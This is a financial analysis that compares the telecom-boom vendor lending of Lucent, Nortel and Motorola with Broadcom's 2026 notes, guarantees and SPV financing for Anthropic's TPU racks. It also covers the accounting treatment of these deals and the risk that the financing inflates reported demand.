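Before 1996, most Americans could buy local phone service from only one company. The Telecommunications Act of that year opened the local market to competition. It required established carriers to connect new rivals to their networks and rent them parts of those networks. New carriers started selling phone lines and fast internet connections, while others built mobile and fibre-optic networks. Established and new carriers raised their spending and borrowed heavily from banks and bond investors, according to a paper published by the BIS, an international bank owned by central banks.

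A new carrier had to buy most of its equipment before it had many customers, and it often wanted more credit than banks would give. Leslie Rogers, who ran North American customer finance for the equipment maker Lucent, told a 1998 conference that suppliers were usually the lenders of last resort, according to RCR Wireless' *VENDORS UNDER CONSTRAINTS TO FUND CARRIERS*. Carriers asked for credit so often that suppliers were competing on it. Rogers said Lucent's own sales team had been shocked to learn that "loans are not investments without repayment expectations".

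Lucent Technologies told investors in its annual report for the year to September 2001 (*Form 10-K*, 2001) that some customers required suppliers to provide or arrange long-term financing as a condition of bidding on a project. In June 2026, Broadcom reported similar demands from its big AI customers.

The equipment makers hoped to sell most of the loans to banks and other investors and lend the money again. This worked while investors were willing to buy telecom debt. After the first defaults, Peterson concluded in the Euromoney article *Vendor finance* that some of the boom's most reckless lenders had been industrial companies rather than banks.

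### Lucent's loans

AT&T spun off its equipment business and the research centre Bell Labs as Lucent in 1996. Lucent's sales grew by more than 17% a year from 1995 to 1999 (Lazonick and March, 2010, *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies*). By 1999 it was the largest telecom equipment company in the world, with 153,000 employees. Tech Monitor described it as the most aggressive of the suppliers that used credit to win start-up carriers as customers.

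Lucent's annual report gives how much credit the company had promised customers and how much they were using. The sales figures exclude businesses Lucent had since sold or was about to spin off.

| | September 2000 | September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees in use | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Available but unused | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Promised but not yet available | $2.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
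| Total commitments | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Sales for the year | $28.9 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Total as a share of sales | 28% | 25% |
| Amount in use as a share of sales | 7% | 14% |

Lucent cut its total commitments by about a third in a year, but the amount in use rose by half. A lender can often cancel unused commitments, but it can't recall money the customer has already spent.

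Some of these loans had terms much like those of Broadcom's notes. They ran for one to ten years, and some borrowers could add interest to the debt instead of paying it.

A provision is a charge against profit that a company records when it expects not to collect money it is owed. Lucent's provisions for customer loans and unpaid bills rose from $66 million in fiscal 1999 to $505 million in 2000 and $2.2 billion in 2001. Three customers, including the American carrier Winstar and the Australian carrier One.Tel, accounted for about $1.3 billion of the 2001 charge. By September 2001, Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion of credit in use, so it expected to lose about 70 cents on the dollar. It recorded another $1.3 billion of provisions in fiscal 2002. In 2003 it recovered a net $223 million, mainly because some customers settled debts that it had written off.

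But Lucent's collapse had larger causes than bad loans. The $2.2 billion provision was about 12% of its $19.0 billion operating loss in 2001, while cutting jobs, closing product lines and writing down assets cost $11.4 billion. About half of the fall in US sales came from Lucent's largest customers, established carriers such as AT&T and Verizon that depended much less on its credit. Most of the rest came from the new local carriers. Lucent said that lending more selectively had also reduced its sales, which suggests that some earlier sales had depended on its credit, but it didn't estimate the amount.

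The loans did more damage because Lucent was already short of cash. It reported profits of $2.4 billion in 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000, yet its operations used up $1.6 billion and $0.7 billion of cash in those years. Customers were paying more slowly, taking an average of 114 days by September 2000. In February 2001 Lucent had to arrange $6.5 billion of new financing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*. By August, all three main rating agencies had put its debt below investment grade. Its shares had fallen to about $5, from as high as $84 at the end of 1999.

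### Winstar

Winstar sold local and long-distance phone service and was building a worldwide broadband network. Judge Sloviter's (2009) appeal court opinion on Winstar's bankruptcy, *In Re*, traces the company's loans from Lucent back to October 1998. Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. In return, Winstar agreed to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. Lucent also had to finance some equipment from other suppliers when it had nothing suitable to sell, so this credit was less restricted than Broadcom's.

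The first loan, from Lucent to Winstar, looked like a success. In May 2000, a group of banks agreed to lend Winstar $1.15 billion. Winstar had also raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion from bond investors. Winstar used some of this money to repay the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent, and Lucent gave up its claim on Winstar's assets.

Lucent wanted to keep the customer, so it provided a second credit line on the same day. Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time, and the new loans had much weaker collateral. Winstar filed for bankruptcy 11 months later, on 18 April 2001. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion, but it and the bankruptcy trustee agreed that its valid secured claims came to about $21 million, roughly 2% of the amount claimed.

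Lucent had therefore recovered its first loan from new lenders and investors, not from what Winstar earned from phone customers. Such a repayment shows that a borrower can still raise money, which may stop being true within months. The same caution applies if Anthropic repays Broadcom by selling shares.

Winstar also bought goods it did not need. After a 21-day trial with 39 witnesses, the bankruptcy judge found that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its own revenue (Rosenthal, 2005, *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*). Winstar's purchases in the last month of a quarter, when Lucent was trying to reach its sales targets, averaged eight times its purchases in other months. Some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

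The worst example was Lucent's sale of software to Winstar in September 2000. Lucent first proposed a $25 million deal, but the price grew about fivefold within nine days. Winstar paid $135 million, though less than $20 million of the software was of any value to it. Lucent supplied the money in advance through later-dated credits, so the deal came close to round-tripping.

Lucent could demand such purchases because Winstar needed its loans. It threatened to stop funding Winstar and to stop paying a Winstar subsidiary for construction work. When Lucent's competitor Siemens lent Winstar $200 million in late 2000, Lucent insisted on taking nearly all of it and received $188.2 million, which the bankruptcy court later ordered it to return. The appeals court agreed that Lucent was close enough to Winstar to count as an "insider". A trustee can recover payments made to an insider up to a year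 before a bankruptcy, instead of the usual 90 days.

Broadcom would find it much harder to put this kind of pressure on Anthropic. Winstar was a small company running out of money, while Anthropic has plenty of cash and several other suppliers. Broadcom's leverage would grow if Anthropic ran short of cash and began to rely on the notes.

### The accounting case against Lucent

The SEC (2004) charged Lucent with securities fraud in May 2004, alleging that it had improperly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax income in fiscal 2000. In at least ten deals, Lucent employees had promised customers credits or other incentives outside the contract to persuade them to buy. Some employees hid these promises from Lucent's finance department or misled it about them.

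A hidden promise can change the value of a sale or mean that no sale has happened yet. If a supplier sells a switch for $100 but privately promises the customer a $30 credit, the actual price is $70. If it promises a full refund for returning the switch, it may have no revenue to record until the customer decides to keep the switch.

The SEC also charged nine current and former Lucent employees, along with a Winstar officer who had helped disguise the timing of a side agreement in the software sale. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation.

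Lending to customers was lawful, and the SEC's case concerned the sales Lucent recorded, not its decision to lend. The disputed revenue was about 4% of Lucent's sales for the year. Lucent could have kept accurate accounts and still lost most of the money it lent to Winstar and One.Tel. The lending and the accounting were connected in the Winstar software deal, where Lucent used its power as Winstar's lender to obtain a sale that it then recorded improperly.

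### Nortel, Cisco and Motorola

The Canadian company Nortel was one of Lucent's main rivals. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001 put its customer financing at $5.2 billion at the end of 2000, of which customers were using $1.1 billion after provisions. The total equalled about 18% of that year's sales, which CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery* put at $28 billion. Nortel sometimes lent customers money for installation and running costs too, which Broadcom's notes cannot cover directly.

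A year later, Nortel's total had fallen to $2.1 billion. Some customers had cut their orders or no longer met the conditions for borrowing, which released Nortel from its promises to lend. But it had set aside $887 million against about $1.35 billion of loans in use, so it expected to lose about two-thirds of them. Banks and investors had regularly taken over its customer loans in 1999 and 2000 but largely stopped in 2001, and Nortel warned that it would have to keep far more of its future loans itself.

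Nortel extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications in 2000. According to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, NETtel filed for bankruptcy that October, and the highest bid for its assets in December was $21.4 million.

Cisco, which makes the routers that direct internet traffic, lent on a smaller scale. eWeek reported that by April 2001 Cisco had offered customers $1.1 billion that year from a $2 billion programme, mostly as leases. The whole programme equalled about a tenth of Cisco's $18.9 billion in sales in the year to July 2000.

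Motorola's largest bad loan was to Telsim, Turkey's second-largest mobile phone company. Starting in 1998, Motorola supplied Telsim with equipment and $2 billion of financing, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Telsim did not repay the $2 billion, which was equal to about 5% of Motorola's $37.6 billion of sales in 2000.

Motorola had taken Telsim shares as collateral. Telsim's owners, the Uzan family, then tripled the number of shares and created a new class that could elect most of the board, which left the collateral worth far less, Courthouse News reported. In *Motorola Credit Corp. v. Uzan* (2003), Judge Rakoff found that the family had committed "a huge fraud" and siphoned off more than $1 billion of the lenders' money. He awarded Motorola $2.13 billion in damages.

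Telsim is a useful warning about collateral and about lending too much to one customer. That one dishonest borrower cost Motorola almost as much as Lucent set aside for all its customers in 2001. The case is a poor guide to what happens when demand falls short, because Telsim's owners diverted much of the money.

Lenders have also called on suppliers' guarantees. In 1996 Motorola guaranteed bank loans to Iridium, a satellite phone company that was buying Motorola's satellites. Iridium defaulted, and Motorola paid the banks $743 million in late 1999, as Phillips reported for the news service ComputerWire.

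### How closely Broadcom and Anthropic match

The biggest difference between Anthropic and the new carriers is Anthropic's revenue. The carriers had some customers, but they spent on the assumption that earnings would soon rise sharply. When earnings didn't, several large carriers went bankrupt. Jato, an internet carrier with a $50 million credit line from Lucent, ran out of cash after it had to call off its IPO, according to eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*. Anthropic already had annualised revenue of more than $47 billion in May 2026, and its IPO succeeded.

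But Anthropic, too, needs much more revenue, or more money from investors, to pay for all the computing it has ordered. It is far less likely to fail within a year or two than the telecom borrowers were, but its risk over the full life of its contracts is more like theirs.

The telecom companies built far more capacity than anyone needed. Most of the long-distance fibre they laid in the boom carried no traffic when the market collapsed. Lazonick and March cite a 2005 Wall Street Journal article headlined "Why the glut in fiber lines remains huge". The glut arose partly because better optical equipment let each fibre carry much more data. Many of the equipment makers' borrowers built local or mobile networks, so the unused long-distance fibre is only partial evidence about what the loans paid for. Winstar's unused software and warehoused equipment are more direct evidence.

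Anthropic's fast revenue growth suggests that customers are using the computing capacity it already has. Nobody can tell whether they will use the new TPU capacity until it is running. A much more efficient way to compute could also leave AI chips unused, as happened with fibre. Unused chips would soon become outdated, unlike fibre, which stays useful for decades.

Broadcom's lending is much larger relative to its business than the telecom companies' was. The $42 billion note facility is about 65% of its past annual sales of roughly $64 billion, compared with 28% for all of Lucent's commitments in 2000 and 18% for Nortel's. Adding the limits on Broadcom's guarantees brings the total to nearly 1.8 times its sales, although that sum may count some of the risk twice. Broadcom's sales are growing quickly, which will reduce these ratios.

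Broadcom is in a stronger position than Lucent was in other ways. Anthropic had issued no notes by 2 August, whereas Lucent's customers were already using $2.0 billion of credit in September 2000. Broadcom's operations also generate plenty of cash, while Lucent's were consuming it even before the crash. But Broadcom's notes and both of its large guarantees depend on one company, whereas Lucent spread its credit over many carriers and still took well over half of its 2001 provision on just three of them.

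The telecom lenders recovered little from repossessed equipment. The best offer for NETtel's assets was 14% of the credit Nortel had extended. Lucent ended up owning the almost finished mobile network it had built for One.Tel, which was of little use without a carrier to run it. Carriers were failing at the same time, so there was plenty of second-hand equipment for sale but hardly any buyers.

TPU racks should be easier to resell than a half-built phone network because they are standard machines in data centres with power and cooling. Google already runs its own services on TPUs and could buy the racks, as could other AI companies that use TPUs. The price would depend on why Anthropic had failed. If it had lost customers to a competitor, that competitor might want its chips. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, Broadcom would face the same problem as Nortel. If Anthropic defaulted with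 $20 billion outstanding on the October financing and the racks sold for 14% of that, or about $2.9 billion, Broadcom would owe about $11.6 billion under the reported formula.

Disclosure was patchy in the telecom boom. Lucent and Nortel published their total commitments, but eWeek complained that equipment makers reported vendor financing in "myriad ways", making it hard to follow. Lucent did not disclose the side promises described in the SEC's case. Investors can learn far more about Broadcom's deals, although they waited six months to learn of the notes. No evidence has emerged of secret promises like Lucent's, or of Anthropic taking chips it doesn't need.

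Broadcom also closely resembles the telecom equipment makers in how much it relies on outside lenders. Nortel could promise its customers billions because banks were willing to take over the loans. When the banks lost interest, Nortel had to choose between lending more of its own money and losing sales. Some of Broadcom's lenders nearly withdrew from the October deal. If they become more cautious, Broadcom will face the same choice with much larger sums.

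### Who makes the comparison today

Most of today's comparisons with Lucent are about Nvidia. They became common in September 2025, after Nvidia and OpenAI announced their letter of intent. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement had made investors more uneasy about a bubble, and that some analysts were starting to worry about Nvidia's habit of investing in its own customers. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared Nvidia's figures with Lucent's and found the similarities "striking" but thought the differences mattered.

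In November 2025, Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a seven-page memo responding to a newsletter that had accused it of circular financing. Nvidia denied using vendor financing to increase its sales, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. The company also cited its public accounts to argue against comparisons with accounting frauds such as Enron, WorldCom and Lucent, Reuters reported. It acknowledged that its newest chips had lower profit margins and higher warranty costs than earlier ones.

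The investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry were not persuaded by Nvidia's memo. Both are known as short sellers, who profit when a company's shares fall, so their incentive to criticize Nvidia was as strong as Nvidia's to defend itself. The technology critic Edward Zitron, in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, saw the memo as an attempt to preempt concerns that had been building in the news.

Nvidia had a good case that it had not committed fraud like Lucent's. Lucent recorded sales improperly and hid promises to customers, and a publicly announced investment is not evidence of either. Nvidia's denial of vendor financing is less convincing now that it has guaranteed the value of the Ohio data centres where OpenAI will lease computing.

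Broadcom could make the same defence against a charge of fraud, but it could not deny that its agreement with Anthropic is vendor financing. Lending can be unwise even when it is accounted for properly. Lucent lost far more on permitted loans than it paid for breaking accounting rules.

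## What the financing does to reported demand

A supplier that helps finance its own sales can give investors an inflated idea of demand even if it follows every accounting rule. Broadcom's reported demand consists of its revenue, orders and forecasts. Any of these can outpace end demand, which is what customers pay Anthropic and other AI companies for their services.

### Revenue, orders, forecasts and end demand

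| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter to 2 August 2026 | Whether anyone is using the chips yet |
| Firm orders | $164.6 billion for chips and software on 3 May 2026 | Who placed them and who will finance them |
| Forecasts | AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028 | Whether customers will have the sites and the money |
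| End demand | $17.0 billion of revenue at Anthropic from July to September 2026 | How much its customers will buy in later years |

Broadcom (2026) announced total revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter to 2 August, up 86% from a year earlier. AI chips brought in more than half of that. XPUs made up 73% of the AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

Broadcom records the revenue from most of its products when title and control pass to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia. A chip can therefore count as revenue months before anyone switches it on, and a late data centre does not necessarily delay that revenue. Tan told analysts he was confident of shipping $350 billion of AI chips over the next two years, but worried that customers might not have all 30 gigawatts running by then.

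The $164.6 billion of firm orders excludes contracts that customers can cancel at will and contracts of a year or less. Broadcom expected to turn about 30% of the total, or $49 billion, into revenue within 12 months. The total includes a long-term contract for custom AI chips signed that quarter. Broadcom didn't name the customer, but in April it had announced long-term deals involving both Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease is probably not in the total, because American accounting rules treat leases separately from sales contracts.

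Orders have been growing faster than revenue. Broadcom took more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter to 3 May and recognised $10.8 billion of AI revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By the same date, it had promised to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services from its suppliers, nearly all of it in fiscal 2027 and 2028. If credit has inflated the orders Broadcom receives, its suppliers may build too much capacity as well.

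The forecasts go furthest beyond actual deliveries. Four quarters like the latest would bring in $67 billion of AI revenue, and the target for fiscal 2028 is more than three times that. Tan called the outlook cautious and said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" if data centre sites and supplies were not limited. That suggests Broadcom has more willing buyers than it can serve, though some may need financing to buy. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, said the company was helping two AI labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow and the significant upfront investments", SiliconANGLE reported.

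Anthropic's revenue is the best available measure of end demand for the chips that Broadcom helps it finance. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At its July to September 2026 pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. But Mowshowitz, using a slightly lower early figure, put growth from the previous quarter at 45%, which he considered poor by Anthropic's standards. Revenue could also overstate lasting demand, because some of Anthropic's customers may be start-ups that pay with investors' money.

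### Anthropic's share of Broadcom's AI sales

Broadcom does not publish Anthropic's share of its sales. It estimated that its five largest end customers together accounted for about 45% of revenue, or $10 billion, in the quarter to 3 May. Anthropic is not due to become its largest customer for custom chips until 2027, according to the Reuters story on KSL. If at least one customer was still bigger in that quarter, Anthropic accounted for less than half of that $10 billion, or under 22.5% of revenue.

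Mizuho estimated in April that Anthropic would provide Broadcom with $21 billion in revenue in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. That would be about 36% of Broadcom's targeted AI revenue in both years. Macquarie analysts saw a $40 billion opportunity in Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks*.

Tan's own figures imply a similar amount. If $350 billion of chips fills about 30 gigawatts, Broadcom earns roughly $11.7 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, the 3.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's April agreement would be worth about $41 billion to Broadcom. OpenAI expects to deploy about 1.3 gigawatts of its Broadcom-designed chip in 2027, which would be worth about $15 billion.

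These estimates could be too low if Broadcom sells complete racks. The June financing cost about $35 billion a gigawatt, three times Tan's implied figure, because a rack contains memory and other parts that Broadcom does not make. A company that buys parts and controls the finished rack before selling it normally records the full price as revenue, while one that arranges the sale records only its fee. Selling racks could therefore sharply raise Broadcom's revenue from Anthropic, even if Anthropic was buying no more computing than before.

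### When Broadcom may record a sale

Under American accounting rules, a company can record revenue from a sale only if it will probably collect substantially all of the money it is due. It applies this test when the contract starts and repeats it only if circumstances change significantly. If a customer fails later, the supplier normally records a bad debt and leaves its past revenue unchanged. A credit boom can therefore produce years of revenue growth that suppliers never reverse, because they record the losses on a different line.

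The rest of the accounting depends on whether Broadcom leases the racks itself, sells them to an SPV or sells them for cash.

#### Leasing the racks and accepting notes

Accounting rules treat some leases as sales. In these "sales-type" leases, the customer gets most of the equipment's value, so the lessor records revenue when it makes the equipment available. Accountants commonly classify a lease this way if it covers at least 75% of the equipment's remaining life, or if the present value of the rent is at least 90% of the equipment's value. In an operating lease, the lessor keeps the equipment on its books and records the rent as revenue over the term.

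Small changes in assumptions can therefore move billions of dollars of revenue from one year to another. Anthropic's lease runs for five years. If Broadcom expects the racks to last six years, the lease covers 83% of their life and counts as a sale. If it expects seven, the lease covers 71%, and Broadcom would spread the revenue over the five years unless the lease met one of the other tests.

Paying rent with a note wouldn't add to Broadcom's revenue under either type of lease. Under a sales-type lease, Broadcom would already have recorded the revenue, and the note would replace part of the rent it was owed. Under an operating lease, Broadcom would count the quarter's rent as revenue whether Anthropic paid with cash or a note, as long as Broadcom expected to collect.

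If Broadcom doubted from the start that Anthropic would pay, it could not treat the lease as a sale. In an operating lease, doubts about payment would limit Broadcom's revenue to what it had collected, and a promise to pay later would hardly count. The notes add most to Broadcom's reported revenue if Anthropic is temporarily short of cash but still looks likely to pay in the end.

#### Buying back its own chips

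Cape Fear Advisors concluded that Google was the seller of the June racks. If that is right, under its original contracts Broadcom would have sold chips to Google, bought them back inside finished racks and leased those racks to Anthropic.

Under American accounting rules, a supplier that has to buy back what it sold, or a larger product that contains it, may have to treat the original deal as a lease or a loan instead of a sale. Passing the contracts to Apollo removed that complication, but Broadcom has not said whether accounting influenced the decision.

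#### Selling to an SPV and guaranteeing the lease

When Broadcom sells racks to an SPV, it can normally record the revenue once the SPV controls them. Broadcom must also show that the buyer will pay, which is little trouble because the buyer is the SPV, and it pays with its lenders' cash. Anthropic's ability to pay five years of rent matters to the lenders, and to Broadcom as guarantor, but recording the sale no longer depends on it.

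Promising to support the racks' resale value doesn't by itself prevent Broadcom from recording a sale, as long as it has no right or duty to buy the racks back. Before American companies adopted the current revenue standard around 2018, a manufacturer that guaranteed a buyer's resale value generally had to treat the deal as a lease.

The guarantor still has to record the guarantee as a liability at its estimated fair value, which is roughly what an independent party would charge to take the same risk. If it gave the guarantee as part of a sale, it typically deducts that value from the sale price. For example, if the SPV pays $100 for the racks and the guarantee is worth $2, Broadcom would record $98 of revenue from the racks and recognise the other $2 gradually as its risk fell.

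Broadcom would have to consolidate the SPV, meaning include it in its own accounts, if Broadcom both controlled the decisions that most affect the SPV's results and stood to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant. The June guarantee alone, with its $29 billion limit, probably meets the second condition. The first is harder to judge because Apollo sponsors the June SPV, but after a default Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, and those decisions would greatly affect the lenders' losses.

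Consolidating the SPV would change Broadcom's reported debt more reliably than its revenue. The SPV's roughly $35 billion of debt would be added to the $66.7 billion that Broadcom already owes. Any sale from Broadcom to the SPV would be eliminated as an internal transfer, but Broadcom would then report the lease to Anthropic directly. If that were a sales-type lease, Broadcom would still record most of the revenue at the start.

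#### Selling for cash

In an ordinary cash sale, Broadcom records the revenue when the customer takes control of the goods. It keeps no financial interest afterwards, apart from warranties and similar promises. Even a cash sale can depend on credit, since the customer may have borrowed the money from a bank.

#### What Broadcom has disclosed

Broadcom described the collection test in its accounts for the quarter to 3 May, but gave no policy for leases in which it is the lessor. It had only $2.8 billion of property, plant and equipment on that date, so it could not have been leasing out tens of billions of dollars of racks under operating leases.

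It disclosed the June guarantee as an event after the end of the quarter but did not give the guarantee's fair value or say whether it would consolidate the SPV.

The SPV's debt is hard to trace from Anthropic's side too. Shortly before the June deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cited reports that the parties intended the structure to be off-balance-sheet. Cape Fear Advisors later had to piece the debt together from four other companies' filings.

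### One $100 sale in three forms

Suppose a set of racks costs $100. In the first case, Anthropic leases them for five years at $20 a year, ignoring interest, and pays the first year's rent entirely in notes. In the second, Broadcom sells them to an SPV with a guarantee on October's terms, which cover 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount minus whatever the racks sell for. Assume again that the guarantee is worth $2. The third case is a cash sale. After one year, Broadcom's position would look like this.

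| | Lease treated as a sale, with rent paid in notes | Sale to an SPV with a guarantee | Cash sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue recorded from the racks | $100 | $98 | $100 |
| Cash received | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Still owed to Broadcom | $100, made up of a $20 note and $80 of future rent | $0 | $0 |
| Most that Broadcom could have to pay | $0 | $58 | $0 |

The revenue from these deals would look almost the same. But if Anthropic defaulted at that point, the notes proved worthless and the racks sold for $30, Broadcom would end up with $30 from the lease, $72 from the SPV sale after paying the lenders $28, and the full $100 from the cash sale.

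Under an operating lease, Broadcom would instead record $20 of revenue in the first year, hold a $20 note and still own the racks. It would have just as little cash as under the sales-type lease, but investors could tell much better from its revenue how little Anthropic had paid so far.

Investors can look for this problem by comparing revenue with cash. Until May, Broadcom was collecting its revenue quickly. Its operations produced $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 May, more than its net income of $9.3 billion. Customers owed it $10.8 billion, or about 44 days of sales. Adding back the $600 million of unpaid bills it sold to financial institutions that quarter raises the figure to 47 days. Lucent's customers were taking 114 days to pay by September 2000.

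That evidence predates the guaranteed financings. The comparison would also miss some of their effects, because an SPV pays promptly in cash even if the final customer is weak. Notes and long leases might be recorded as long-term assets instead of unpaid bills. Investors would need separate figures for those balances and for revenue from sales to SPVs.

### Cheap credit as a discount

Selling the $100 racks for a five-year note at 9% would amount to a 14% discount if other lenders would have charged Anthropic 12%. Under the revenue rules, Broadcom should then record $86 of revenue and count the rest of what it receives as interest over the five years. But Broadcom has to judge what rate another lender would have charged, and if it decides on 9%, it records the full $100. The discount then appears later, as interest that is too low for the risk or as a bad debt. Neither would reduce the gross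 margin that analysts use to judge whether Broadcom is cutting prices.

The right interest rate for Anthropic's notes is debatable. Investors who lent against the June racks without Broadcom's protection charged 8.5%, even though they had a claim on the hardware. By comparison, a rate of 9% looks low for notes that, as far as is known, have little collateral. But the right to convert the notes into shares may be worth a good deal, which would justify a lower rate.

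A guarantee can also hide a discount, because it lowers Anthropic's rent while the SPV still pays Broadcom the full price. Even at the upper limit of the estimated interest savings, the October guarantee would be worth to Anthropic about 7% to 9% of the $63 billion financing. If Broadcom deducts the guarantee's fair value from revenue, its accounts will show at least part of the discount.

Hidden discounts can distort measures of demand because a price cut usually sells more chips. If Anthropic orders racks at an effective price of $86 each and Broadcom reports the sales at $100 each, investors may conclude that customers would buy as many at $100. They could then overestimate sales in later years, when credit might cost more.

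### How much demand the financing creates

Without Broadcom's financing, Anthropic would have made some of its purchases at the same time, some later, and some never. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so any estimate of the three shares has to rest on indirect evidence.

The notes cannot have added directly to the $16.7 billion of AI revenue, because Anthropic had issued none by the end of that quarter. The June financing might have, because Broadcom closed it during the quarter and the one-gigawatt deployment it covers had already begun. AI revenue rose by $5.9 billion from the previous quarter. At $11.7 billion a gigawatt, Broadcom would need to have delivered half of that order in the quarter to account for the whole increase. That seems unlikely, because the racks arrive in about 16 stages and Broadcom also started shipping OpenAI's first chip and a new TPU for Google. But the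 financed racks could explain part of the increase.

#### Sales that would have happened anyway

Anthropic's need for computing looks genuine. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion, about 29% of its revenue, on short-term computing. Companies usually rent computing at short notice when their long-term contracts don't supply enough, and Anthropic did so even though it led to a loss. It would therefore want more chips even without Broadcom's financing.

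Anthropic's growth could also slow without falling behind Broadcom's AI targets, which require Broadcom's own revenue to double in a year. Anthropic could match that by growing 19% a quarter, and at 45% a quarter its revenue would more than quadruple. The average annual rent on the Broadcom lease, about $25 billion, has already fallen as a share of Anthropic's revenue, from more than 80% of run-rate revenue in April to 37% of annualised revenue in the third quarter.

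A shortage of chips doesn't prove that paying customers need all of them, because Anthropic uses some of its computing to train new models. Anthropic's growth has also slowed while its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which further weakens this evidence. Broadcom's $125.2 billion lease will run for years after the quarter in which Anthropic was short of capacity.

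#### Sales brought forward

Thuener's remark about bridging a gap describes customers who expect to be able to afford the chips later and buy them now on credit. Buying this way makes sense for a fast-growing company, but it can badly distort a supplier's growth rate.

Suppose that, without credit, a customer would buy $10 billion of chips in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third. In each of the first two years, credit lets it bring forward half of what it would have bought the following year. The credit ends after the second year.

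| Year | Sales without credit | Sales with credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $70 billion | $70 billion |

The customer buys the same amount overall, and what it can afford doubles every year. But the supplier's sales first look twice as strong as they are, then fall by a third. To avoid the fall, lenders would have to provide another, larger round of credit. A supplier that had built factories for the second year's sales would have too much capacity in the third, even though end demand had not weakened.

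#### Sales that depend on the credit

At June's price per gigawatt, the two guaranteed financings pay for about 2.8 gigawatts. Anthropic's known TPU capacity through Broadcom, counting the June order and the April agreement, is about 4.5 gigawatts. Roughly three-fifths of that capacity therefore relies on lenders whom Broadcom has promised to protect, which is a large share for a company whose revenue is growing so fast.

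Even so, Anthropic could have paid for some of these racks itself. The two financings total $98 billion, and Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the IPO. Buying all the racks outright would have used three-quarters of that cash, much of which Anthropic needs for its commitments to other suppliers. It would more plausibly have bought fewer racks or bought them more slowly. The guarantees therefore seem to have affected the size and timing of its orders more than whether it ordered at all.

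If three-fifths of the $42 billion Mizuho forecasts for 2027 comes from racks in guaranteed SPVs, those racks would account for roughly $25 billion of Broadcom's revenue that year.

| Share of those sales that would not have happened in 2027 without the guarantees | Revenue | Share of Broadcom's $115 billion target |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $6.5 billion | 6% |
| Half | $13 billion | 11% |
| All | $26 billion | 23% |

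The bottom row is hard to believe, given Anthropic's cash and its shortage of computing capacity. The top two are more realistic, though the total would be higher if Broadcom gave similar help to OpenAI that year or if it sold whole racks and recorded their full price.

Some of the extra sales would also come at the expense of other chipmakers. If Anthropic would otherwise have rented Nvidia's or Amazon's processors, Broadcom's credit increased demand for TPUs but not for AI computing as a whole. Such a switch matters to Broadcom's investors, because a rival could win the sales back with better terms, but it matters much less to anyone judging whether the industry is building too much.

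Broadcom's forecasts for fiscal 2028 depend far more on credit than its reported revenue does. Its programme with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and Tan's $350 billion corresponds to about 30 gigawatts over roughly the same period. If these plans largely overlap, up to two-thirds of the capacity behind the forecasts would need outside lenders, who have so far agreed to finance only about 2.8 gigawatts.

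## What Broadcom could lose

Broadcom could lose money on three commitments if Anthropic stops paying its bills. It will accept up to $42 billion of notes, its lease backstop from June covers up to $29 billion, and its residual value support from October covers about $43.5 billion. The three limits add up to about $114.5 billion, almost five times the cash Broadcom held on 2 August 2026.

Broadcom is very unlikely to have that much at risk at one time. The guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays rent, while the notes can build up only as rent falls due. The total also counts some racks twice if the notes can fund rent on racks that Broadcom has guaranteed.

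### How the exposure rises and falls

A simple model shows how the three promises offset one another. Assume that they cover different racks, that all the June racks are running by the end of 2026 and all the October racks by the end of 2027, and that Anthropic pays off each lease evenly over five years. Also assume that, from the start of 2027, it pays $2.1 billion of each quarter's rent to Broadcom in 9% notes. If Anthropic never defaults, the most Broadcom could lose at the end of each year is as follows.

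| End of year | June backstop | October support | Notes with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $29.0 billion | $0 | $0 | $29.0 billion |
| 2027 | $23.2 billion | $43.5 billion | $8.7 billion | $75.4 billion |
| 2028 | $17.4 billion | $34.8 billion | $18.2 billion | $70.4 billion |
| 2029 | $11.6 billion | $26.1 billion | $28.6 billion | $66.3 billion |
| 2030 | $5.8 billion | $17.4 billion | $39.9 billion | $63.1 billion |
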